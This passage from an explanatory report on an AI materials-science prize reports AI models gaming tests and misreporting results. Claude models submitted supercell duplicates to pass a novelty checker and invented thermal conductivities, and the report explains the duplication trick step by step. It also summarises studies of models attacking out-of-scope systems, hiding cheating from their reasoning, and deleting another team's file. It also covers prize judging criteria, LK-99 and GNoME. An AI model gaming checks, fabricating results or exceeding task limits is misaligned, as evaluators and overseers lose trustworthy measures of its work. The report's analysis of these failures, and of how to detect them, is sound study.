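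Both results are more than a year old, and AI models have improved greatly at mathematics since then, so current models would very likely score much higher. Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that a model could solve the cuprate problem, because each test question has a known answer and includes enough information to reach it. Part of the work on the cuprates is deciding which measurements a theory has to explain.

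### Reading 40 years of cuprate papers

*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested a skill closer to that work, which is answering questions about the cuprate literature as an expert would, including where the experts disagree.

The researchers gathered 3,279 papers, mainly from the references of 15 review articles, and used a language model to pick out the 1,726 that reported experiments. A panel of 12 experts then wrote 67 questions. Four of the six systems tested, ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, answered from their training and the web. The other two, Google's NotebookLM and a system the researchers built, answered from the collected papers. The experts graded the answers for balance, completeness, brevity and support from experiments, without knowing which system had written them.

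The two systems that used the collected papers did better, especially on completeness and evidence, but they still missed a lot. One question was about the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a composition at which one state of matter changes into another at absolute zero. The experts listed ten kinds of evidence, including the strange metal's resistance and the change in the density of mobile charges where the pseudogap ends. The best answers covered only a few of the ten.

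Several of the researchers worked at Google, which makes NotebookLM, but the blind grading limits any bias. The systems tested are also old, and newer models can read many papers in one session and check their own answers.

A selected library of papers may still give models an advantage, even if the scores are out of date. A model searching the web has to work out which of the many claims about the cuprates have held up. The models in Discovered Materials' trial had internet access, but if they didn't also have a good collection of papers, they may have been at a disadvantage on the cuprate problem.

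Language models can also extract data from the literature. Itani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Superconductor Discovery*, used them to collect 78,203 records on 19,058 compositions, with details such as Tc and pressure. They fine-tuned language models on these data to predict Tc from a compound's composition or structure. The fine-tuned models did about as well as older machine-learning methods, and sometimes better. The models also proposed new compositions for a chosen Tc, but nobody had verified these.

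Predictions like these could help experimenters decide what to make. They wouldn't win the cuprate prize, because a model can learn which mixtures of elements tend to have a high Tc without explaining what pairs the electrons. The predictions are also least reliable for compounds unlike any in the training data, where a theory would be most useful.

### From simulation to the laboratory

AI agents can already do some of the routine work of computational research. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a group of agents that carries out a complex simulation method from start to finish. The method is difficult to set up, and the agents are meant to let many more scientists use it.

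This could help with the grain and interface problems, which require huge numbers of simulations with slightly different structures. An agent could prepare the simulations and rerun any that fail. But repetition doesn't remove errors in the existing methods. If a potential creates too many dangling bonds, the average over a thousand simulations will still include too many.

Few AI-designed materials have been made and measured in a laboratory. The two ruthenium-boron superconductors that machine learning helped to choose are one example. Microsoft researchers also used their MatterGen model to design a material with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. The model proposed an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and a sample made by a partner laboratory had a bulk modulus of 169 gigapascals. That is a reasonably good match, though other scientists dispute that the compound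 was new. Both successes involved specialised models and human chemists, so they do not show that a general AI agent could have designed, made and measured the materials alone.

Discovered Materials has also made and tested materials. According to EconoTimes, the products that the company says it matched during its time at Y Combinator were thermal-interface materials, which fill the gaps between a chip and its heat sink. They are not used to insulate the layers inside a stack. The company has not said that any of the materials came from the benchmark, and it is unclear how much its AI agents contributed.

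Kristin Persson, who leads the Materials Project, a large database of computed materials, said in a Berkeley Lab article that "making a material is not for the faint of heart." To turn a successful sample into a product, the material also has to work inside a device, and a manufacturer has to be able to produce it in quantity at a reasonable cost.

Investors are still putting in large sums. *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (Dina, 2026) reports that CuspAI, a British company, raised $450 million, 50 times Discovered Materials' seed round, at a valuation of $2.6 billion. CuspAI has more than 45 partners in a programme to develop materials with AI. Such support gives researchers money for experiments, which they need more than further lists of crystals.

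Discovered Materials says it will try to make any benchmark material that comes with a plausible recipe, and it has started on the one from GPT-5.6 Sol. By 20 October, it had not reported success or given a date for the next step.

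## How did AI models cheat in the company's benchmark?

Discovered Materials caught two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, gaming Material Discovery Bench. Both submitted copies of a single crystal as new materials, and Fable 5 also made up thermal conductivities. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without achieving what the task's designers wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning. NIST, the US government's standards institute, explains that developers have to design the training tasks carefully, or the model may learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

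### One crystal, 58 submissions

In one early run, Fable 5 submitted the same compound of carbon and hydrogen 58 times, describing it with larger and larger supercells. The company's novelty checker tested only whether the submitted cell was unique, so the copies passed. Opus 5 submitted one material 10 times in a single run.

A simplified crystal is enough to see how the trick works. Take a cell 3 ångströms long with one carbon and one hydrogen atom, and ignore the other two directions. Programs usually record an atom's position as a fraction of the cell's length. Put two copies of the cell end to end, treat them as one cell, and all the numbers except the carbon at 0 change:

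| | Original cell | Doubled cell | Doubled cell after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (ångströms) | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Number of atoms | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Carbon at | 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Hydrogen at | 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.4 |

The original and doubled cells both put carbon atoms at 0, 3 and 6 ångströms and hydrogen atoms at 1.2, 4.2 and 7.2, with the pattern repeating every 3 ångströms. They describe the same crystal, but a checker that compares cells as submitted will classify the doubled one as new.

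A program can detect the copy by looking for a shift, shorter than the cell, that moves every atom onto another atom of the same element. In this example, a shift of half the doubled cell's length works. The carbon at 0 moves to 0.5, and the carbon at 0.5 moves to 1, which is the start of the next cell. The two hydrogens swap places in the same way. The crystal therefore repeats every 3 ångströms, and rewriting it in a cell of that length gives back the original numbers.

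A model can describe one crystal with many different supercells. In three dimensions there are 7 ways to double a cell, 13 to triple it, 35 to quadruple it and 31 to make it five times as large. Including the original cell, that gives 87 descriptions of the same crystal, though symmetry makes some of them equivalent.

Standard software can reduce a cell in a fraction of a second, so this loophole is easy to close. A model could still get past an exact comparison by moving one atom a thousandth of an ångström, which breaks the exact repetition. The checker should first let the atoms settle into their lowest-energy positions, which usually undoes such a small change, and then ignore any tiny differences that remain. It could also compare energy per atom, κ and dielectric constant, because none of these depends on the choice of cell.

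It is harder to decide how much difference to ignore, since a loose tolerance would merge crystals that really are different. Widdowson and Kurlin (2024), in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate the materials space*, measure novelty as a distance, so a crystal can be more or less new instead of simply new or not. They argue that researchers need automatic checks for duplicates now that robotic laboratories promise many new materials. Duplicates can also appear without cheating. Reviewers have found thousands of near-duplicates in GNoME's database of predicted crystals, including more than 1,000 pairs of identical files.

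### Invented thermal conductivities

On another run, Fable 5 made 15 submissions in a row with an invented thermal conductivity. The prompt called for only "measured thermal conductivity values". "Measured" presumably meant calculated with the simulation tools, since nobody had made the crystals. The model had also been told that the grader would recompute the thermal properties of every submission.

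Inventing a value for κ takes almost no time compared with calculating it, and the material can still pass when somebody recomputes the value, as long as the true κ is above 20. If one material in three passed this way, 15 guesses would produce about five passes without a single calculation. The other ten wouldn't hurt the model's score unless the company deducted points for them. Discovered Materials doesn't say how many of the 15 passed or whether it deducted points for failures.

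Recomputing κ protects the score, but it leaves the company to do the work that the model skipped. A better fix would be for the benchmark software to reject any κ that doesn't match a result in the log of the model's calculations, before anyone uses computing time on the material.

### The diamane ladder

The company also published a note and a table that Fable 5 wrote partway through a run. Both are about diamane, a diamond film a few atomic layers thick with hydrogen on both surfaces. A film with n layers of carbon has the formula CₙH, so each added layer gives a new composition. Fable 5 called the series a "diamane ladder" and was about to build C₈H, because each composition would add a candidate scoring about 0.74.

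| Material | Dielectric constant | κ | Origin of κ, according to the model | Score in the model's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₂H | 4.47 | 684 | measured | 0.89 |
| C₃H | 4.83 | 660 | never measured | 0.83 |
| C₄H | 5.01 | 658 | measured | 0.80 |

The scores equal 4 divided by the dielectric constant, so the model's target seems to have been 4. The published limit is 10, and the company doesn't explain the difference. Thicker films are more like ordinary diamond, whose dielectric constant is about 5.7, so the scores should fall slightly with each new film, towards 0.70, but Fable 5 still had a reason to keep going.

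The κ of C₃H lies between those of its neighbours and may be a sensible estimate. Fable 5 labelled it as an estimate in its own table, but there is a problem if it then submitted it as a measured value.

Submitting the series is less clearly cheating than submitting supercells, because the films are different crystals and a chemist who found one good film might well try thicker ones. But seven versions of hydrogen-coated diamond don't give a chip maker seven independent options, since whatever makes one hard to grow will probably affect the rest. The company could count such a family once, or give less credit to materials that are more similar to earlier submissions.

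Even without cheating, a good score here may not mean that the material meets the aim. In a crystal of stacked diamane films, heat should travel easily along each film but poorly between films, because only weak forces hold them together. A stacked chip needs heat to pass through the insulator, but the company's published conditions set one threshold for κ without giving a direction.

### Confusion in OpenAI's models

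The company says OpenAI's models tried to game the objective less, but became agitated, fatigued or confused in long runs. Midway through one run, a summary of GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning mentioned needing "some relaxation time" and perhaps a calming walk. The founders say they have had no trouble with reward hacking from GPT-5.6 Sol, which tops their leaderboard.

Text like Terra's is weak evidence that a model is tired in any human sense. A more ordinary explanation is that the model can lose track of the task. A run uses up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once, so the model has to rely on shortened notes about its earlier work. Shorter sessions that each start from a checked summary might help. The company hasn't said how often runs went wrong like this or whether this affected the scores.

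### How much can one company's examples establish?

The company published examples of cheating but did not say how often models cheated. Fable 5 may have had more than 90 runs, based on its submissions and average score. If it cheated only in the two runs described, the rate would be about 2%, but the company may have picked the two clearest cases out of many. The 58 copies came from what the company calls an earlier run, which may not count towards the published results.

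The company says in a heading that Fable 5 "lies and cheats". The copies and invented numbers are documented, but lying implies an intention to deceive. Fable 5's note about 0.74 per candidate is fairly good evidence that it was trying to collect points, though it doesn't settle whether the model regarded the supercells as a trick.

Detection is another weakness. The founders say they read the models' reasoning, look for reward hacking and fix the loophole afterwards. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and when asked about it later, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6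 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the cheating in 40%. Sol may therefore have gamed the materials benchmark more than the founders noticed.

### Other tests of the same models

Sol does cheat in other tests. In AISI's tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, within set rules. Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, compared with 9.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Typical methods were searching the internet for the answer and attacking computers that weren't part of the task. AISI treats these rates as minimums because its automatic monitor can miss cases. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying intent to deceive.

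Sol's cheating also made an assessment by METR unreliable. METR, a nonprofit, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. R&D World reports that Sol's result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

Fable 5 also cheated outside materials science. Compagna (2026) tested it on 200 tasks that involved fixing security flaws in software, and reported "record cheating" in *Claude Fable 5*. WireByte's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports 38 confirmed instances.

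Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. In four cases, a prompt against cheating made it more common. Fable 5 fits this pattern, since it invented conductivities even though the instructions prohibited it.

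### Are newer models better?

The models in the company's benchmark date from August or earlier, and their successors cheat much less in at least one test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

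| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Opus 5, which submitted the same material 10 times in the company's benchmark, cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the top few models could easily change. OpenAI's models did better than Anthropic's, which matches Discovered Materials' impression but not AISI's results. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

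Discovered Materials singled out Fable 5 and Opus 5 for cheating and reported none by Sonnet 5. Anthropic's own assessments were more favourable to its larger models. In June, the company rated Sonnet 5 as less well aligned than its recent Opus and Mythos models, and Mythos shares its underlying model with Fable. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Fable 5 summarised its own coding work dishonestly in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic also saw Fable 5 adjust its behaviour to please a suspected grader and present reward hacking as good engineering practice, according to a reader's summary of the *System Card*, the company's safety report on the model.

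Both developers have acknowledged serious cases. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Faisal reports that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Anthropic has since paused its riskiest reinforcement learning, according to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, and has built a reward-seeking version of Claude to study.

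Models that rarely cheat on ordinary tasks may cheat more often on very hard ones. *Reward Hacking* reports that Mythos Preview cheated in 7.8% of AISI's runs, but in 37.5% of Anthropic's tests on coding problems with no honest solution. The latter rate was 20.0% when the prompt told it not to cheat. An agent that spends days on the cuprates without making progress is in a similar position.

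## How could judges tell that a problem had been solved?

A theory or simulation can be free of mathematical errors and still be wrong about the material, so judges of the Discovered Materials prize would have to compare it with measurements, preferably ones the entrant has never seen. They can't leave much of the checking to a computer, as mathematicians now can with proofs.

### What a computer can check

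On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it is 17 million lines of code long. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than six months. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

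This was possible because the proof was written in Lean, a proof assistant. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians rewrite an argument as code that Lean can verify. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two other programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as it appears in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

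Experts had vetted that statement before the proof existed. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore couldn't word the hypothesis to suit the proof. It adds that nobody yet understands the proof.

The prize problems have no such statement to check against. Even if someone proved in Lean that the Hubbard model superconducts at U = 8t, physicists would still have to find out whether a real cuprate behaves like the Hubbard model. Lean could help with parts of an entry, such as confirming that a new functional obeys the straight-line rule for fractional electrons, but it can't confirm that the functional gives the right band gap for nickel oxide.

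### A possible test for each problem

Discovered Materials has published no criteria for a solution, so these tests are only illustrations.

For the cuprates, judges could ask entrants to predict the maximum Tc of ten compounds that chemists have made but not yet reported. Machine-learning models can also predict Tc, so a theory should do clearly better than the best of them. A theory that was only as accurate as that model would have about a 2% chance of getting half the model's typical error over ten compounds by luck, assuming the errors are random and independent. A theory could still pass this test with the wrong mechanism, so judges could also ask entrants to predict a measurement on which rival theories disagree, such as how quickly the density of electron pairs falls as the charge-transfer energy rises in a cuprate where nobody has measured this.

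For the silicon interface, a laboratory could oxidise wafers at several temperatures and pressures, count the dangling bonds by electron spin resonance, and keep the results sealed. Entrants would receive only the furnace settings. A test that accepted any answer within a factor of three would be too easy, because untreated interfaces usually have between 10¹² and 5 × 10¹² dangling bonds per square centimetre. A program that always answered 2.2 × 10¹² would be within a factor of 2.3 of any value in that range. The settings should produce a wider range, or the judges should also score how well entrants predict the change from one wafer to the next.

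Blind measurements would suit the grain problem well. Two laboratories could measure the thermal conductivity (κ) of 20 new films, while entrants predicted it from images of the grains and the films' chemistry. The films shouldn't be too thin, because uncertainty in the resistance of the contact above them would then have a large effect on the measured κ. A film 1 micrometre thick with a κ of 86 has a thermal resistance of about 12 × 10⁻⁹ m²K/W. If the contact's resistance is uncertain by 2 × 10⁻⁹, the measured κ could be anywhere from 73 to 104. For a 5-micrometre film, the same uncertainty gives a range of 83 to 89. The company also wants to design better heat conductors, so the winner should have to specify a film that somebody else grows and measures.

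For the light problem, judges could choose 12 combinations of material and laser pulse, half of which cause a lasting change, and keep the results sealed. Someone guessing at random would get at least 11 right only about once in 300 attempts. Entrants should also predict the size and duration of each change. Simon and colleagues' prediction for CaC₆ is the right kind because it specifies the material, temperature and pulse in advance.

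A new density functional is the easiest of the five to test, since judges can run it themselves. They could freeze the code, apply it to 50 solids with unpublished measurements, and record the computing time. The main difficulty is comparing the results fairly with experiment. Atoms vibrate even at absolute zero, which makes diamond's unit cell more than 0.01 ångströms larger than a calculation with motionless atoms would give. If the permitted error is 0.02 ångströms, judges have to correct for this first.

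### The Clay rules

The best-known precedent is the Millennium Prize, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out rules that its board adopted in 2018. An author must publish a solution in a refereed journal of worldwide repute, or in another outlet that the institute approves, rather than submit it to the institute directly. The solution must then survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts on the problem.

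The process is slow. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010, the only one of the seven it has awarded. He turned it down, partly because the institute had not given equal credit to Richard Hamilton, whose method the proof used. The current rules let the institute include the author of earlier work in an award.

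The Riemann proof is now a test of these rules. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the proof historic but did not shorten the process. It says its rules rest on correctness and on "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Computers verified the proof within a day, but if a journal published it in early 2027, the institute could award the prize in 2029 at the earliest.

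Such rules would be hard for a startup to adopt. If a winning entry spent a year with referees and then waited two more, Discovered Materials would be about four times its present age when it had to pay. Entrants might reasonably worry that the company will no longer exist by then, so it would help to have a third party hold the $1 million from now on. The company could also pay in stages, with a small sum for passing a blind test and the rest once other groups have confirmed the result.

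A ban on direct submission like Clay's would defeat part of this prize's purpose, because the company needs to see failed attempts as well as successful ones to measure AI's progress from the entries. Clay can wait for solutions to appear because a plausible one would be "effectively unmissable", according to its rules. But physicists could easily overlook a correct cuprate theory among the many published ones.

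General acceptance is also a weaker guide in this field. Clay may measure it by counting articles and conferences about a solution, and awards given for it. Superexchange and spin fluctuations would both score well on articles and conferences, but they can't both be the main cause of pairing. A panel that relied on acceptance alone might never award the prize for a cuprate theory, or might award it to the most popular one.

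Discovered Materials could easily copy other Clay rules. The institute ignores any paper that doesn't address the specific questions in its official description of the problem, and Discovered Materials could write such a description for each of its five problems. Clay also bars serving members of its board and scientific advisory board from winning. A similar rule would matter at Discovered Materials because its advisers work on closely related problems, and the rule should also cover the company's staff and agents. Clay can make a small award for a counterexample that shows a problem needs rewording. An entrant who proved that K₃C₆₀ never superconducts under light might deserve a similar award.

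Some prizes are awarded faster, but their judges only have to choose the best research among the entries, not decide whether a decades-old problem has been solved. One is AAAS's *Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute and Science Prize for AI Accelerated Research*, which has a top award of $30,000 and closes to entries on 13 December 2026. The Chen Institute and Science's *Procedures for Entry* allows three months for review and sets July 2027 as the deadline for naming a winner. Entrants need at least one peer-reviewed paper from the previous three years, so referees have already done some of the checking.

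### LK-99

In July 2023, Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and Young-Wan Kwon claimed in *The First Room-Temperature Ambient-Pressure Superconductor* that their material, LK-99, superconducted up to 127 °C. LK-99 was a lead phosphate with some of the lead replaced by copper. The resistance of their sample dropped sharply near 105 °C, and a piece of it partly floated above a magnet.

LK-99 has one copper atom for every six phosphorus atoms, but the phosphorus came from copper phosphide, Cu₃P, which brings in 18 copper atoms for every six of phosphorus. Many of the 17 extra copper atoms combined with sulfur from the lead ingredient to form copper sulfide. The resistance of copper sulfide drops steeply at about 104 °C, when its crystal structure changes. A group at the Institute of Physics in Beijing measured this drop in copper sulfide alone. Researchers at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart grew LK-99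 crystals without the impurity and found an insulator with a resistance of millions of ohms. Other groups showed that ordinary magnetism could make a fragment half-float. Most physicists considered the matter settled within about a month.

The Korean team did not withdraw the claim. A Korean review committee asked for original samples and never received any. In March 2024, Hyun-Tak Kim, who had joined the team for a second paper, presented a version of the material with added sulfur at an American Physical Society meeting and again reported superconductivity. No independent group has confirmed the result.

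Simulations briefly made the claim look stronger. Within about ten days, DFT calculations showed electron states in LK-99 that theorists associate with superconductivity. But the calculations assumed that the copper sat at a particular place in a perfect crystal, and they couldn't show that the sample was full of copper sulfide. Judges should expect the same weakness in an AI-written entry that consists only of simulations.

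### The A-Lab

Four months later, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It chose recipes, mixed and heated powders, and identified the products from their X-ray patterns. In 17 days, it reportedly made 41 of 58 target compounds.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, questioned the X-ray analysis within days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues, including Palgrave, reviewed the A-Lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. In some cases, the calculated pattern plainly didn't fit the measured one. They also thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which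 two metals are mixed at random.

The targets came from DFT, which usually assumes that each metal has its own fixed places in the unit cell. Heat favours mixing. If two metals share their sites equally and at random, the disorder lowers the free energy by

kT ln 2

per mixed atom, or about 0.07 eV at 1,200 K. An ordered crystal that is 0.05 eV per mixed atom lower in energy at absolute zero would therefore lose to the disordered one in the furnace. Ordering usually produces extra peaks in the X-ray pattern. Without these peaks, there is little reason to claim the ordered compound, and the disordered one may have been in the literature for decades.

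Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a human expert could do a better X-ray analysis, but maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous system could do. Both sides could be partly right, since a robot that makes known compounds without help is still useful, even though making them doesn't support a claim of 41 new ones.

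### GNoME's list

Google DeepMind announced on the same day as the A-Lab results that GNoME had predicted about 380,000 stable crystals. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of them in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found little evidence of any compound that was new, believable and useful. Some were slight variations on known crystals, and others contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which hardly anyone could use. They also objected to calling the predicted crystals materials when nobody had shown a use for them.

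Google DeepMind stood by its paper and replied that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. That is good evidence that GNoME can identify stable crystals, but it doesn't address the complaint about usefulness, and the crystals made so far are only about 0.2% of the list.

### What a panel would need

Judges should ask for both a recipe and an original sample. If a second laboratory follows the recipe and fails, the entrant can blame the laboratory's technique, as happened with LK-99. Judges who test only the original sample may confirm a real effect that comes from an impurity. Similarly, for software, someone outside the team should run the entrant's code on cases the judges choose, and someone else should try to reimplement the method from its description. Running the code would also catch made-up results such as Fable 5's conductivities.

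Test data can leak into training, especially with AI models that can search the internet. The simplest protection is to make the measurements after entries close. Where that takes too long, a laboratory can publish a cryptographic hash of its results file at the start. The hash is a short code calculated from the file that doesn't reveal its contents. When the laboratory later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches, so nobody can change the results unnoticed.

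A novelty test has to catch near matches as well as exact ones. The A-Lab's targets were absent from the databases in their ordered form, and Fable 5's supercells passed a checker that compared only unit cells. For theories and methods, judges would have to decide how much of a solution is the entrant's own. Microsoft's Skala already improves DFT by some measures, so someone who retrained it on solids could win while adding little. A rule like Clay's on earlier work would let a panel divide the money.

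### Too many plausible entries

AI models can write a long, fluent theory of superconductivity in minutes, but a specialist might need a day to find the mistake in it. If 500 entries arrived and three experts each spent a day on every entry, the panel would need 1,500 working days, or about seven years of one person's time. At $1,000 per expert per day, the reading would cost $1.5 million, which is more than the prizes.

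Volunteers who check mathematics face the same problem. In May 2025, a newcomer to a Lean forum posted code on the Riemann hypothesis and asked for help validating it (Lean community, 2025). The newcomer described the code as complete and error-free, and said it included an equivalence between the hypothesis and another statement. That equivalence alone wouldn't prove the hypothesis, even if the code ran perfectly. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician on the forum, replied that the community wasn't interested in AI-generated "slop".

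Organisers can handle many entries more easily when a program does the scoring. The University of Illinois' *Machine learners from across the globe accept the challenge to develop models* (2025) describes a contest to predict how well molecules withstand light, in which 174 of 500 entrants submitted a total of 729 solutions. The organisers allowed each entrant up to five.

A limit like this also reduces lucky wins. If each of N worthless entries has a chance p of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is

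1 − (1 − p)^N

If 100 entries each had a 1% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 63%. To keep that chance below 1% with 1,000 entries, each entry's chance of passing by luck must be no more than about one in 100,000. No single test of ten compounds or 12 laser pulses is that strict, so anyone who passed would have to take a second test with new samples.

The company could therefore require every entry, including a cuprate theory, to begin with a page of numerical predictions. A program would score these first, and experts would read only the entries with high scores. This would be unfair to a good theory that explains the pseudogap but can't yet predict a Tc, so the judges might accept predictions of other quantities. A language model could also sort the entries, as one did for the company's synthesis recipes, but entrants could test drafts on similar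 models until they found wording that scored well.

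## What can the prize show about AI progress in science?

Unsolved problems remain useful as a test of AI as models improve. An ordinary benchmark can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one once models answer nearly every question, and questions with known answers tend to leak into training data. Unsolved problems have no known answers to leak. Schock reports that Sridhar wants the five problems to serve as fixed points and expects the entries to show whether models are improving. Frontier models made almost no progress in the company's own trial, which provides a rough baseline.

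A problem can become easier to solve while its wording stays the same. Suppose a model explains the cuprates in 2028. By then, experimenters may have found out whether the pseudogap line ends inside the superconducting dome, and that result could have made the solution possible. The company could test this by giving the 2028 literature to a 2026 model. If the older model still failed, more of the credit would belong to improvements in the models.

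### What keeps a problem open

Better reasoning won't help much if the missing piece is a measurement. The Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering (MICDE), at the University of Michigan, is building a public list of open scientific questions around this distinction. MICDE's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas* sorts problems into three classes:

- pure reasoning, where existing data and theory already contain the answer but nobody has put it together;
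- compute-bound search, where scientists have a model they trust but too many possibilities to try;
- measurement-limited problems, where the data fit several answers or the models aren't trustworthy enough, so somebody has to do new experiments.

MICDE's list, *The Atlas*, leaves out problems limited by measurement. Every entry needs a question, the form an answer would take, and a way for an independent group to check it. The original proposal, *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, described the excluded problems as "waiting on the world" and the others as "waiting on the decision", meaning that someone only has to decide to work on them and pay for the computing. OpenAI is a partner, so a company whose models may attempt the problems is helping to draw up the list. In August 2026, the list had four problems, all in theoretical physics, and its materials section was still empty.

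The prize problems aren't on the list, and most of them would fall into more than one class.

DFT fits best, because wavefunction methods can supply the reference energies without a laboratory. For solids this takes a lot of computing, and someone also has to find a functional form that uses the results well, so the problem takes both reasoning and computing. Measurements matter most for materials like nickel oxide, for which the wavefunction methods also work poorly.

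Computing is also the main obstacle for the silicon interface. Physicists know the equations, and experimenters have counted the dangling bonds, so answers can be checked against those counts. Schmidt Sciences' *AI for Actionable Matter Modeling*, a pilot programme to improve such simulations, explains that they often leave out defects, interfaces and disorder, which take a lot of computing and are hard to represent. But a compute-bound search also needs a model that scientists trust, because even a faster search will find the wrong structures if its interatomic potential doesn't get the defects roughly right.

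The grain problem needs more laboratory work, because real boundaries vary widely and experimenters have measured relatively few of them individually. A method for pure silicon might need only more computing, but a method for any ceramic would probably need new measurements as well.

The cuprate problem is the hardest to classify. Forty years of experiments may already contain the answer, in which case solving it takes only reasoning and it is an excellent test for AI. But several theories survive because the data don't clearly rule them out, which fits MICDE's description of a measurement-limited problem. A model could propose the right theory next year, and physicists might still need a decade of experiments to recognise that it is right.

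The best-known dispute about light's effect on materials is whether K₃C₆₀ really superconducts under a laser pulse, and settling it will probably take a more sensitive magnetic experiment. The company's broader question is why light changes the behaviour of materials, and it isn't obvious what form an answer would take. As publicly described, that question wouldn't meet MICDE's entry criteria.

### Does success in mathematics carry over?

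AI has done very well on reasoning problems in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, an OpenAI model presented a possible solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar question about the equations of fluid flow. In *Which million-dollar math problem could AI solve next?*, Bischoff describes mathematicians speculating about what would follow. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, followed in November.

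Famous successes alone can't give a success rate, because they leave out the failures. MICDE cites more useful figures from one large effort, which solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 per attempt, the whole effort would have cost about $106,000, or roughly $12,000 per solution.

Some of this ability should carry over to materials science, since much of the work on the prize problems is mathematics or programming. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains that AI methods have improved bounds on decades-old mathematical problems by generating and scoring many candidates. This works because checking a candidate takes very little time or computing. Density functionals are fairly similar, because a computer can test a new one on a few dozen small crystals in hours. A model with enough machines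 could therefore try thousands of variants before anyone needed a laboratory.

Zitnik's field, biomedicine, is different because each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Much of materials science has the same difficulty. *Discovered Materials to use AI agents to find better materials* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Sridhar's estimate that Ramdas made perhaps 20 guesses a day as a doctoral student, while the company's agents make thousands. At 2,000 a day, the agents would produce 28,000 guesses in the two weeks a laboratory needs for a serious attempt at one material.

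Models also have less data to learn from in materials science. The US Department of Energy points out that AlphaFold, the basis of a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, learned from a public databank that researchers had been filling since 1971. By contrast, scientists have data on certain fundamental properties for only 200 of the 100,000 to 200,000 known inorganic compounds.

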